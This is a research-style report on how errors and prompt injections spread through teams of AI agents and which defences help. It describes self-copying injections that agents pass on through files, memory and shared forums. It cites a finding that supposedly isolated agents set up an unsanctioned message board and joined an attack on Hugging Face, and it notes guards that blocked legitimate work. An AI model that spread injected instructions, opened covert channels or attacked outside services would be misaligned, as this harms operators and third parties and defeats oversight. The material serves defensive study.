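| Group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |

The specification seems to have worked differently from the safety lead. It hardly changed how often agents tested the program, but it apparently led coders to choose more cautiously within their own parts. Only combining the two reliably brought teams level with a single agent for every model. The combination also worked best in the news task, except with Opus 4.6, where the team remained 8 points behind.

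Peer review didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either. Making one agent responsible for safety worked better than making all of them responsible, as diffusion of responsibility would predict.

A third set of experiments, on consulting proposals, gave similar results. With Opus 4.1, teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's. All the models in these experiments came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may respond differently.

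The invoice team could apply this by assigning one agent to check the finished program against the tax office's published rules. That agent would have to read the rules itself, because a check against the researcher's report would repeat the original error. It would also be an attractive target, since the team would rely on its approval and it might have permission to change everything.

### Instructions that copy themselves

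An ordinary error spreads only to agents whose work depends on it. A coding agent passes on a wrong exchange rate because its program needs a rate, but an agent that books meeting rooms would have no use for it. A self-copying instruction is a prompt injection that also gets the agent to pass it on, for example in messages or shared files, so it can reach agents whose work has nothing to do with its content.

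It may also change less as it passes between agents than ordinary information, which agents often reword, shorten or drop. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), agents usually copied the instructions unchanged, and the success rate stayed about the same from one agent to the next.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of financial agents, distinguishes two ways an error can spread. A self-copying instruction compromises each agent that passes it on. A single compromised agent can also post false information in a shared forum, where honest agents repeat it while working as intended. Protecting individual agents against injected instructions helps only in the first case, because the honest agents in the forum aren't following injected instructions.

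The early spread of a self-copying instruction depends on two numbers. If each compromised agent reaches $k$ others and compromises each with probability $p$, it produces $kp$ new compromised agents on average. The outbreak tends to grow if

$$kp > 1.$$

To keep spreading, an instruction would need to reach more than 200 agents at the lowest success rate in the public prompt injection competition (0.5 percent) and about 12 at the highest (8.5 percent). The comparison is rough, because the competition didn't test self-copying instructions and an attacker would choose one that worked unusually well, but it shows why shared forums are risky. If every agent reads every post, $k$ is the number of agents minus one, so a population of a few hundred could sustain an outbreak even when each agent resists almost every attempt.

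#### From 2024 to 2026

Researchers demonstrated attacks that spread by themselves in the first years of language-model agents. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), the Morris II attack showed that self-copying prompts could spread between applications built on language models. Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) then showed that malicious instructions could pass directly from one agent to another within a team. Agent Smith, another 2024 attack, spread through simulated populations of agents that could read images, and the number of compromised agents grew exponentially at first. Researchers still test new defences against it, as in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026).

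In more recent simulations, infection spread more slowly but still reached most agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studied three populations for each model, each with 30 agents that exchanged files.

| Model | Share of agents compromised |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90–100% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77–97% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60–80% |

The attack compromised about one new agent every two time steps, or every two to three with GPT-5.6 Luna. This steady growth suggests that the main limit on the attack's speed was how often agents exchanged files. In such a population, slower sharing would give defenders more time but might not change how many agents the attack eventually reached.

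Long-term memory also matters. Some agents can edit a file of notes about themselves, which their software loads into their standing instructions at the start of each session. *Mind Viruses* found that these agents were much more susceptible. Agents without such a file often overlooked or dismissed the instruction to spread the message when they started a new session.

Susceptibility varied greatly between models, and more capable models weren't always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in these tests. The first agent refused the instruction, deleted it and warned the next agent. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A one-paragraph warning cut the spread to almost nothing, according to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026), though an attacker who knew about the warning might find a way around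 it.

Researchers have also moved from purpose-built simulations to software that people use. *AgentWorm* (2026) demonstrated a self-copying attack on a widely used agent framework in a controlled test. The framework had security controls that could have stopped the attack from spreading, but none of the public configurations the researchers examined had the critical ones switched on.

OpenAI found the same weakness in its own testing. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-Red, the company's internal system for finding attacks, discovered self-copying injections in simulated environments. Agents copied the injections into their own emails and files. OpenAI, which disclosed the finding on September 25, 2026, saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models to resist such instructions.

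### Links that nobody planned

All these estimates of spread depend on knowing which agents can reach each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had shared an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, and that many of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A diagram of the intended system would have shown no links between those agents, so its spectral radius would have been zero. Before using the growth condition to judge a team safe, an operator would have to check where its agents can leave messages for one another, including places that nobody set up for that purpose.

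## Does the surface attacked matter more than the position of the failure?

The position of a failure seems to affect the quality of a team's output more than the surface attacked does. A wrong exchange rate spoils the coder's program whether the researcher supplied that rate or someone changed it in transit. The surface matters more for what else the attacker can do, such as run code or steal invoices, and for how easily the team can recover.

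### What the two surfaces have in common

Agents know their peers only through messages, so an attacker who controls every message that the researcher agent sends can do anything that a compromised researcher could do by writing to its peers. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) similarly points out that attackers need different abilities to enter a system in different ways, but that the false information then spreads through the same channels between legitimate agents.

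To imitate a compromised agent, an attacker must control all of that agent's outgoing channels, and the number of channels depends on the agent's position. The researcher, the coder and the reviewer each have one, to the orchestrator, while the orchestrator has four.

Attacking the channel resembles compromising the coder only in its effect on messages. A compromised coder also gives the attacker its tools, permissions and secrets, including any key it signs messages with, none of which a channel attacker gets directly.

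A channel attacker can, however, make honest agents disagree. Suppose the orchestrator tells both the coder and the reviewer to use the daily rate, and an attacker changes only the reviewer's copy to the monthly rate. The reviewer then rejects a correct program, and the orchestrator looks like a Byzantine agent although it is honest. A compromised orchestrator could also send two versions of its own message, but a channel attacker can do this in the name of several honest agents at once.

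Changing an honest agent's messages can make agreement harder than compromising the agent. Consensus covers only the honest agents, so a compromised reviewer doesn't have to agree with the rest of the team. If the reviewer is honest but an attacker changes its messages, it still has to reach the same answer as everyone else.

However, an honest sender can help the team recover. If the orchestrator repeats the reported rate back to the researcher over an intact channel, an honest researcher can point out the change, whereas a compromised one would confirm the false rate.

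### Both surfaces in the same six systems

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested both surfaces in the same systems. Their AutoTransform method rewrites an agent's role description so that the agent does its usual job but adds errors that are hard to notice. Their AutoInject method leaves the agent unchanged and adds errors to its messages, normally in a fifth of the lines or sentences of each one.

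The six systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Two were chains, two were flat groups whose agents talked in both directions, and two were hierarchies in which a higher-level agent guided or judged the others. The systems wrote programs, answered maths questions with hidden traps, translated sentences and judged which of two chatbots had given the better answer. In the main tests, the researchers disturbed only an agent that did the work itself, such as a coder, never one that handed out tasks. The table shows how many points each kind of system lost on a scale of 0 to 100.

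| Structure | GPT-3.5, faulty agent | GPT-3.5, corrupted messages | GPT-4o, faulty agent | GPT-4o, corrupted messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 17.4 | 17.4 | 37.1 | 23.0 |
| Flat group | 10.4 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| Hierarchy | 6.4 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| Average | 11.4 | 12.1 | 18.2 | 11.3 |

With GPT-4o, a faulty agent did more harm than corrupted messages, while with GPT-3.5 corrupted messages did slightly more. Averaged over both models, the surface attacked made a difference of about 3 points. The structure made a difference of 18 points. Chains lost an average of 23.7 points, flat groups 10.5 and hierarchies 5.5.

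Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' advantage to the higher-level agent receiving several versions of the answer from agents doing the same sub-task. If they are right, the extra answers matter as much as the hierarchy. The invoice team also has an orchestrator in the middle, but only one researcher, so the orchestrator has nothing to compare the researcher's report with.

Neither comparison is entirely fair, because the two methods didn't introduce the same number of errors. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 agents to put syntax errors in 20 percent of their lines of code, the agents put them in an average of only 1.6 percent. GPT-3.5 agents also tended to stop playing their faulty role when teammates asked for corrections, whereas GPT-4o agents kept to it better. The larger loss from faulty GPT-4o agents may therefore reflect how well the model followed instructions rather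 than a general difference between the attack surfaces.

Two of the six systems handled only the programming task, which left MetaGPT as the only chain and CAMEL as the only flat group on the other three tasks. A weakness of either framework could therefore be mistaken for a weakness of its structure.

The hierarchies' advantage held up with another model, Llama 3.1 70B. With a faulty agent, hierarchies lost 9.2 points, flat groups 37.8 and chains 61.9. With corrupted messages, they lost 20.5, 40.2 and 35.1. Which surface did more harm again depended on the structure, but hierarchies lost least on both. A test of two four-agent teams on the maths questions is much weaker evidence. The star lost 6 points with a faulty agent and 8 with corrupted messages, while the full mesh lost 8 and 12. The set had only 50 questions, so the star's advantage was one question with a faulty agent and two with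 corrupted messages.

These models are all old, so the size of the losses is a poor guide to current teams. The comparison between structures is more likely to hold for them than the comparison between attack surfaces, because it depends less on how well a particular model plays a faulty role.

#### Errors that helped

Corrupted messages improved the result in 10 of the 36 combinations of system, task and model, by at most 12.1 percent. None of those 10 involved a chain. A faulty agent improved the result in only one combination.

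In one example, an agent noticed an error inserted into a program and asked for a correction, and the coder also fixed an older mistake. Huang and colleagues also suggest that an odd message can restart a debate that has stalled because all the agents run on the same model and keep repeating themselves.

In both cases the error helped because it was easy to notice. Errors that looked normal did more harm. On the programming task with GPT-3.5, syntax errors lowered the average score from 64.7 to 47.8, while errors in what the code did lowered it to 39.2. Self-collaboration, a chain that ran its code through a compiler, lost less than a point to syntax errors but 35 points to errors in what the code did.

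#### The Challenger and the Inspector

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on the programming task. The Challenger is an addition to every agent's role description that lets the agent question what other agents send. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts all messages and corrects any errors it finds. These are the scores for Self-collaboration, whose three agents are an analyst, a coder and a tester.

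| Condition | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors added | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Faulty agent | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Corrupted messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Using both remedies recovered 96 percent of the loss from a faulty agent and 93 percent of the loss from corrupted messages. The Challenger did better against corrupted messages and the Inspector did better against a faulty agent, but the differences were six or seven programs out of 164. Huang and colleagues don't conclude which remedy is better for which surface.

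The Challenger added no new agent or information, so the existing agents could evidently have found most of the errors but weren't checking for them. The Inspector reads and can rewrite every message, which makes it a new hub. The scores don't reflect this risk because the experiment didn't include a compromised Inspector.

### How much does a central checker help?

Because the hierarchies in that experiment combined a higher-level agent with extra answers, they can't show how much the central agent contributed. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, come closer to isolating its effect, although they studied ordinary errors with no attacker. The revised version of their paper covers 260 configurations, built from nine models, six sets of tasks and five arrangements:

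- a single agent;
- independent agents, whose answers an aggregator joins together without comparing them;
- decentralised agents, which debate with each other;
- centralised agents, whose orchestrator checks their work before combining it;
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct discussion between workers.

| Arrangement | Error amplification | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% |
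| Independent | 17.2 | 63.0% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 52.3% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 53.7% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% |

Errors grew 17.2 times among independent agents and 4.4 times in a centralised arrangement. Both arrangements send every answer to one central point, so having a central point can't explain the difference. The centralised arrangement adds an orchestrator that checks the answers.

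Kim and colleagues describe error amplification as the extra computation that arises when coordination between agents fails, and they estimate it from the amount of text in each run's records. The figure of 17.2 therefore doesn't mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Their description fits the independent agents awkwardly, because they never communicate and the paper records no coordination failures for them.

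Task failure rates are a plainer measure, and they differ much less. Independent agents failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and centralised agents 1.01 times as often. Decentralised agents failed slightly less often than either a single agent or centralised agents, despite their higher error amplification.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicts performance from the language model's capability, the task and several measures of coordination. It explained about 37 percent of the variation in performance on configurations not used in the fitting, or 41 percent with a different measure of capability. It was better at ranking arrangements, and picked the best one for 87 percent of those configurations.

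Error amplification had no statistically significant effect in the model that included the other factors. The paper also uses one amplification value per arrangement for every task and language model, so the effect of amplification is hard to separate from other differences between the arrangements. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that answers need checking, but not that a central checker makes a team four times as reliable.

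### Which channels matter most?

Li and colleagues measured the importance of position more directly. In each run, they replaced the messages on one channel with plausible but false information and let every agent react normally. An attack succeeded if the team failed a task it had completed correctly without interference. They tested five open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters in eight topologies, on customer-service cases, programming problems and debates.

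In customer service, the most damaging fifth of channels accounted for 59 percent of successful attacks. The average success rate ranged from about 35 percent in a chain to 10 percent in a full mesh. Agent-in-the-Middle, the channel attack that planted instructions, also produced wrong answers most often in chains.

This comparison favours the mesh, because one channel is a quarter of the channels in a five-agent chain but only a twentieth of those in a five-agent mesh. A compromised agent in the mesh would control four outgoing channels. Whether an attacker compromises an agent or a channel should therefore matter little to the output of a chain, where each agent has at most one outgoing channel, but it could matter a lot in a mesh.

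The results also depended on what information each agent had. In the debates, the attacks' average success rate was at most about 7 percent, because every agent had the original question and could work out the answer itself. In customer service, one agent had the customer records and another had the refund policy, so a supervisor that received a false report often couldn't reconstruct the true one.

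#### The diagram is a poor guide

In the customer-service tests, an operator able to monitor only a tenth of the channels would have covered 16.9 percent of the successful attacks by choosing them from the shape of the graph, compared with 15.5 percent by choosing at random. MESA also measures how much the team's ordinary work suffers without a channel or the information it carries. Monitoring the channels it ranked highest would have covered 33.9 percent, close to the 39.6 percent possible with perfect knowledge of the attacks.

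A channel's importance therefore seems to depend mostly on whether the recipient can get the same information elsewhere. When all the agents had the full specification of a program, MESA's ranking was only about one percentage point better than a random choice. The ranking can also go out of date when a system adds agents or reassigns roles while running. Yang and colleagues point out that many studies keep the members, roles and topology fixed, and that fewer examine systems that change in these ways.

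Li and colleagues combined the customer-service ranking with a detector for claims that the recipient's other evidence did not support. Monitoring the top fifth of the channels prevented 32.2 percent of attacks, compared with 14.0 percent for a random fifth and 34.0 percent for all the channels. Placing the detector well was thus nearly as effective as using it on every channel, but about two thirds of the attacks still succeeded.

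#### Consequence and reach

An important channel may be hard to attack. Li and colleagues distinguish a channel's criticality, the harm that false information on it would cause, from its exposure, whether a given attacker could get false information onto it. False messages from internal agents such as the supervisor were often the most damaging, succeeding around 70 percent of the time in a ring, but an attacker would need to compromise such an agent or intercept its messages. Channels carrying customers' statements or database records were easier to influence, but attacks on them succeeded 5 to 18 percent of the time.

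A channel where attacks do less damage may still pose the greater risk if attackers can reach it more easily. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of reaching a channel where attacks cause a wrong decision 70 percent of the time, and a 20 percent chance of reaching one where they do so 15 percent of the time. The chance of a wrong decision is 0.7 percent through the first channel and 3 percent through the second.

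### What happens when the centre fails?

The evidence on central coordination appears contradictory. Hierarchies lost the least performance in Huang and colleagues' tests. But in Zhou and colleagues' study of communication faults, a supervisor with one worker completed 3.2 percent of tasks, about the same as a chain (3.3 percent). A chain with a bypass completed 53.0 percent. In Xie and colleagues' star-shaped teams, an error that started at the hub reached every agent.

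These experiments put the fault in different places and gave the central agent different things to compare. Huang and colleagues disturbed one worker, and the agent above it could look at other workers' answers. Zhou and colleagues' supervisor depended on a single worker for its evidence, except when the bypass provided a second copy. Xie and colleagues planted the error in the central agent itself. A central agent can contain its workers' errors if it checks their work against something independent, but this doesn't protect it from its own errors, which it passes on to all the other agents.

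Many orchestrators accept results without cross-checking them. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports this pattern in 78 records of agent runs, or 53.1 percent. In the paper's example, the orchestrator planned four searches but gave its final answer without running any of them. The pattern isn't evidence of a successful attack, but a compromised worker would benefit from the missing check.

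#### How much worse is a faulty leader?

Huang and colleagues also made higher-level agents faulty. On the programming task, CAMEL scored 25.3 when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3 when the agent following them was. MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder. The differences are small, and both scores for the lower-level agents are the same as the paper's scores for corrupted messages, so the comparison may mix attacks on agents with attacks on messages.

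A maths test in AgentVerse, one of the hierarchies, produced a larger difference. The team answered 14 percent of questions correctly with a faulty solver and a faulty critic, but only 2 percent with a faulty solver and a faulty planner. When the researchers corrupted the same agents' messages instead, the scores were 14 and 12 percent respectively. A planner that plans badly may do more harm than a good planner whose messages contain errors, but the test was small, with each question worth 2 percent of the score.

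Which position matters most depends on how the team is organized. In *Train Locally, Learn Together*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced one agent in a team with a version of the same model that lacked safety alignment. Harmful answers increased most in a hierarchy when the replaced agent was the one that combined the others' analyses, and in a chain when it was the first agent, whose work all the others built on.

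A weak orchestrator may also do less harm than a compromised one. In Kim and colleagues' web-browsing tests, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one in all three model families. A less capable orchestrator can still pass on good work that a compromised one can replace.

#### Weighing the two risks

Suppose three workers each make a serious mistake in 5 percent of jobs, independently of one another, and one uncaught mistake spoils the job. Without a checker, about 14 percent of jobs go wrong. A central checker that never malfunctions and catches four out of five mistakes would reduce this to 3 percent.

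If the checker fails in 5 percent of jobs, and its failure also spoils the job, the share of spoiled jobs rises to about 8 percent. That is still much better than 14 percent, but most of the remaining risk comes from the checker. The checker stops being worthwhile if it fails in more than about 12 percent of jobs.

This calculation suits accidents better than attacks. An attacker can choose where to strike and has good reason to target the checker, so the checker's error rate in normal use matters less than how hard it is to compromise. Having a central agent both read web pages and approve the other agents' work would be poor design, because attackers could easily reach that agent and its failure would do a lot of damage.

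The accounting firm could keep the orchestrator's advantages while depending on it less by having the reviewer also send its verdict directly to the employee. Neither a compromised orchestrator nor an attacker who controlled only the channel between the orchestrator and the employee could then hide a failed test.

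## Which defences work against which kind of attack?

Most defences cover only some kinds of attack. If the researcher signs its report, an attacker can't change the exchange rate in transit without being noticed, but a compromised researcher can still sign a false rate. If the coder has no permission to send e-mail, a hidden instruction can't make the coder e-mail the invoices to an outsider, but can still make it write a faulty program.

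### Signatures and provenance records

To sign a message, an agent combines the text with a secret key to produce a short code. The recipient can check the code without knowing the key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one character. If the signed text includes a serial number, the recipient can also reject a message that an attacker resends.

Signing works well against forged and altered messages. It does little against a compromised agent, which still has its key, or against an honest agent that passes on something false. In the attack on the CaMeL team described earlier, signatures would have made no difference, because the orchestrator itself sent the request that contained the attacker's instruction.

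A provenance record lists where the contents of a message came from. The record for the coder's assignment might show that one sentence came from a web page through the researcher, and the coder's software could then refuse to treat that sentence as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a defence along these lines by extending CaMeL's protection across the boundaries between agents. The extended version stopped every attack on all five models, including the few that had succeeded when CaMeL protected each agent separately.

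Signing lets a recipient reject an altered message, but the recipient then lacks the information in it. An attacker who can alter messages can therefore still keep the rate from reaching the coder. A missing rate is usually better than a wrong one, but the team has to cope without it.

### Narrow permissions

Permissions limit the damage from a compromised agent if ordinary software enforces them. An attacker's text may override an instruction in the coder's prompt not to open client files. But if the coder's account has no access to those files, the coder cannot open them even when it follows the attacker's text.

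The six-agent system in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* had permissions of this kind. The agent that retrieved documents couldn't run code, and the agent that ran code couldn't open the compliance databases. These limits stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. They were much less effective against injection in general, because a misled agent can do harm with its permitted tools. The coder in the invoice team, for example, needs permission to run code and read sample invoices. The firm could still block its internet access, which this job doesn't require.

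Shared memory needs similar limits, since one false note may otherwise reach every agent. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* suggests that dividing up memory and privileges may remain effective longer than general prompt filters. This seems plausible, because an attacker can get past a filter by rewording an instruction, but no rewording will open a file that the agent has no permission to access.

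### Four defences on one system

*Beyond Single-Model Injection*, published in September 2026, also measured how much several defences contribute separately and together. The system it tested analysed financial documents. The attacker controlled some of the content the agents read but none of the agents. The researchers made 50 attempts with each of 14 types of attack.

The study tested four defences: signing with provenance records, permissions based on each agent's role, a filter at every agent's boundary, and an anomaly detector. The filter checked the format and length of messages and looked for hidden instructions. The detector flagged unexpected recipients, unusual message volumes and departures from the normal order of work. The table shows attack success rates in percent, and its last column averages the published figures over the 14 attack types.

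| Defence | User's input | Outside content | Messages between agents | Manipulating the orchestrator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in prompts only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 | 31.2 |
| Signing and provenance | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 | 21.0 |
| Filters at agent boundaries | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 | 18.1 |
| Role-based permissions | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 | 26.1 |
| Anomaly detection | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 | 21.7 |
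| All four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

The paper reports an overall fall from 31.2 to 4.2 percent, although its figures for the four categories average 3.2 percent. By either figure, the combination did far better than any single defence, mainly because each defence covered routes that the others left open.

The result for signing looks too good to come from signing alone. In one of the four attacks on messages, a compromised agent puts instructions in its own output, which it would presumably sign like anything else. The paper credits signing with preventing three of the four. The remaining attack succeeded 28 percent of the time, so even if signing stopped the other three completely, the average success rate would be 7 percent, not the reported 2.8. Part of the improvement may come from the provenance records or from how the researchers delivered the attacks.

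The defences added 225 milliseconds to a job with 15 messages, or 4.7 percent of its running time. False alarms could be a bigger problem than the delay, because the filter wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of harmless content. If that rate applies independently to each message, about 29 percent of harmless 15-message jobs would have at least one false alarm.

### Timeouts, backups and circuit breakers

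None of those four defences helps when an agent stops responding. If the reviewer's reply times out, a backup reviewer can take over the work. After a set number of failures, a *circuit breaker* blocks the orchestrator's requests to the failed reviewer for a while, then lets one through to see whether the reviewer has recovered. In the ContinuityBench test, rejected requests kept returning and overwhelmed the backup provider. A circuit breaker could have given the backup time to recover.

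A backup that shares the first reviewer's channel or model provider may stop responding at the same time. A team may also need to stop a replacement agent from reading old messages. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle* describes CORBA, an attack in which a harmful pattern spreads between agents and blocks useful coordination. A replacement that read the affected agents' conversation could stop working too.

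Timeouts and circuit breakers offer little protection against a compromised agent that keeps replying. Such an agent never triggers a timeout, and a circuit breaker that counts only errors and missing replies would treat it as healthy.

The evidence for these defences also comes mostly from accidental failures. Resending lost messages rescued many failed runs in Zhou and colleagues' study, but an attacker who controls the channel can drop the resent messages too. Defending against that attacker requires a separate route, such as the direct channel from the reviewer to the employee suggested earlier.

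### Checking claims before they spread

Signatures and permissions don't show whether a statement is true. Xie and colleagues therefore built a software layer that checks the claims in each message before the next agent reads it. The layer leaves the agents and the topology unchanged.

1. The layer splits the message into separate claims, each small enough to check on its own.
2. It compares each claim with a record of claims that it has already confirmed. A claim that follows from the record passes, and one that contradicts the record fails. Anything else counts as uncertain.
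3. It either checks the uncertain claims against outside evidence or forwards them with a warning, depending on the mode. A forwarded claim stays out of the confirmed record.
4. If any claim has failed, the layer returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite. Otherwise it releases the message.
5. After a set number of unsuccessful rewrites, a circuit breaker ends the loop. The layer drops the claims that still fail and forwards the ones that are still uncertain with a warning.

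The fast mode checks no uncertain claims, the strict mode checks all of them, and the balanced mode checks only those from influential agents, such as one that combines other agents' work. Suppose the researcher wrongly reports that the tax office accepts monthly rates, and the record contains nothing on the subject. In the balanced mode, the claim would reach the orchestrator with a warning. The layer would check it when the orchestrator, which is influential because it is the hub, tried to pass it to the coder.

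#### What it prevented and what it cost

Xie and colleagues tested the layer in MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph against three kinds of false claim, one stated plainly and two made to look credible. They also tested three existing approaches. The costs below cover only runs that ended with a usable, error-free result. Providers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model processes.

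| Defence | Final result free of the error | Result also usable | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Guardrail on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Rules about which agent runs next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Claim checking, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim checking, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim checking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

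The guardrail and the rules kept the error out of most final results, but usually by stopping the team from finishing. Claim checking let the team keep working, apparently because it removes individual claims instead of rejecting everything around them.

Xie and colleagues report that the layer prevented final infection in at least 89 percent of runs, which is the average for the fast mode. Some combinations did much worse. The fast mode protected only 58.3 percent of LangGraph runs against one kind of credible-looking claim. Against the other kind, all three modes protected 76.7 percent, so stricter checking didn't help.

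The strict mode also used roughly eight times as many tokens and took five times as long as undefended teams in a related test, which used 7,365 tokens and 41 seconds per run. Compared with the fast mode, it used about 36,000 more tokens per job and prevented about five more errors per 100 jobs. That is roughly 700,000 tokens for each additional error prevented, which might be reasonable for a medical decision but not for a routine summary.

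Detecting errors helped little when the layer could not block or return claims. With that ability removed, it kept only 3.1 percent of results free of the error, about the same as with no defence (2.2 percent), and still used almost 35,000 tokens.

The layer also needs a reference to check claims against, and a real team may not have a good one for every claim. In these tests, it used a knowledge base that the researchers had built and an older model, GPT-4o-mini. If the layer confirmed a false claim, it could later reject the correct one for contradicting the record. It also checks statements rather than actions, so it would not stop a compromised coder from copying the invoices somewhere else.

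When the reports are numbers, trimming the extremes limits the influence of false ones much more cheaply.

### Watching how influence spreads

Some attacks are hard to recognise in any single message. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for changes in how strongly agents affect each other. It estimates how much one agent's activity improves predictions of what another does next, compared with using only the second agent's past behaviour. It does this for messages, shared memory, tools, and runtime data such as delays and errors.

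CASPIAN arranges these estimates in a grid with a row and a column for each agent. It then calculates the grid's two largest singular values, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, which measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence. The gap between them is

$$g = 1 - \frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}.$$

In normal work one pattern dominates, so the gap between it and the second pattern, measured as a fraction of the stronger one, is large. In a cascade, influence grows and the second pattern becomes almost as strong as the first. For instance, if the two values rise from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.9 and 0.72, the gap shrinks from 0.75 to 0.2.

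The system starts watching for a cascade when $\lambda_1$ and the sum of the two values are rising while the gap is shrinking. It raises an alarm immediately if influence can travel along a strong enough path through the team and the pattern has either changed abruptly or spread over several channels. Otherwise it keeps watching for $1/g$ turns, rounded up (five in this example). It then raises an alarm if the warning signs are present in at least half of those turns and the pattern has either changed abruptly or spread over several channels.

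Venkatesh and colleagues tested CASPIAN on 2,908 runs in four frameworks, mostly with GPT-5.4. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, CASPIAN detected 79.0 percent of attacks overall. In AutoGen, it detected 86.8 percent, compared with 64.5 percent for BlindGuard, another graph-based detector, and 71.3 percent for a language model that read the complete record. When CASPIAN had access only to messages, its overall detection rate fell to 61.2 percent, so a monitor that doesn't cover shared memory and tools will probably miss many attacks. CASPIAN added less than 1 percent to the running time.

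A 5 percent false-alarm rate can still be impractical when attacks are rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 runs a month and an attacker targets ten of them. The detector would catch about eight, but it would also raise about 500 false alarms, and staff who investigated them all might soon stop taking alarms seriously. The 5 percent figure comes from scores for complete runs, so the rate for alarms raised during a run may differ.

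### Rules for each agent's role

A company can also write down what each agent is for and block whatever doesn't fit. Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, call such a description a charter. It lists an agent's purpose, its capabilities, and the formats and topics of the messages it may send or receive. MAS-Guard enforces the charters with three kinds of check:

- Checks inside each agent look for injected instructions in user input and tool results, and for actions that the user didn't intend.
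- Fixed rules, which ordinary code applies, cover permitted routes, message formats and capabilities.
- Content checks use a language model to judge whether a message fits the sender's and recipient's charters.

Depending on what the checks find, the system lets the event through, asks the agent to reconsider, asks a person to confirm, or blocks it.

Kachuee and colleagues ran six sets of tests with three agent models. Attack success fell from 27.1 to 4.8 percent with GPT-5.6-Terra, from 30.6 to 4.2 percent with Muse-Glimmer-30B and from 30.9 to 8.8 percent with Grok-4.3. Success on normal tasks fell by only 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. AgentDoG, a rival guard, cut GPT-5.6-Terra's success on normal tasks from 50.0 to 25.5 percent.

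More than half of the attacks targeted single agents, so the overall figures are weaker evidence about teams than they seem. A weighted average of the four multi-agent tests shows a smaller improvement for GPT-5.6-Terra, from 14.0 to 5.0 percent. How much each part of MAS-Guard contributed also varied by test, as these attack success rates for GPT-5.6-Terra show.

| Checks in use | Instructions spreading through a team | Private data leaking in a team | Attacks on one agent's input, memory and tools | All six tests |
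|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 23.1 | 44.6 | 27.1 |
| Inside each agent only | 23.8 | 10.2 | 15.0 | 7.8 |
| Fixed rules only | 22.3 | 22.8 | 44.7 | 26.4 |
| Content checks only | 12.0 | 5.7 | 36.6 | 21.7 |
| All three | 11.0 | 5.0 | 13.2 | 4.8 |

Protecting each agent separately did almost nothing to stop instructions from spreading through a team, while the content checks halved their success. The fixed rules made little difference because many attacks used permitted routes and valid formats. The rules would matter more against an attacker who tried to open a new route.

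FIDES, a defence that keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans the work, did even better on the two team tests in the table, with attack success rates of 1.2 and 0.0 percent. But as with claim checking, a more restrictive defence can be less useful. FIDES lowered success on normal tasks across the six tests from 50.0 to 43.3 percent.

MAS-Guard also had advantages that a real company might lack. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the charters after seeing each public benchmark's documentation and sample cases, though not the cases used for scoring. A company writing charters for its own agents won't have examples of the attacks it will face. MAS-Guard also doesn't cover channel attacks that bypass its checks, so it doesn't replace signing.

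Even with good charters, the checks sometimes blocked legitimate work. In one harmless case, MAS-Guard blocked a request for documents because it flagged the agent as collecting too much, although the request covered only authorised information. In another case, an attacker had added an instruction to a legitimate research request. MAS-Guard blocked the whole request, which stopped the attack but left the user with no research.

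### Tracing a failure to its source

After a failure, a company needs to know which agent to repair and which results to discard. CASPIAN tries to identify the source while an attack is still spreading. In the three frameworks where Venkatesh and colleagues measured this, it named the right agent in 73 to 86 percent of successful cascades. Its success rate fell to between 33 and 51 percent when it also had to identify the agent that passed the problem on and the agent that amplified it.

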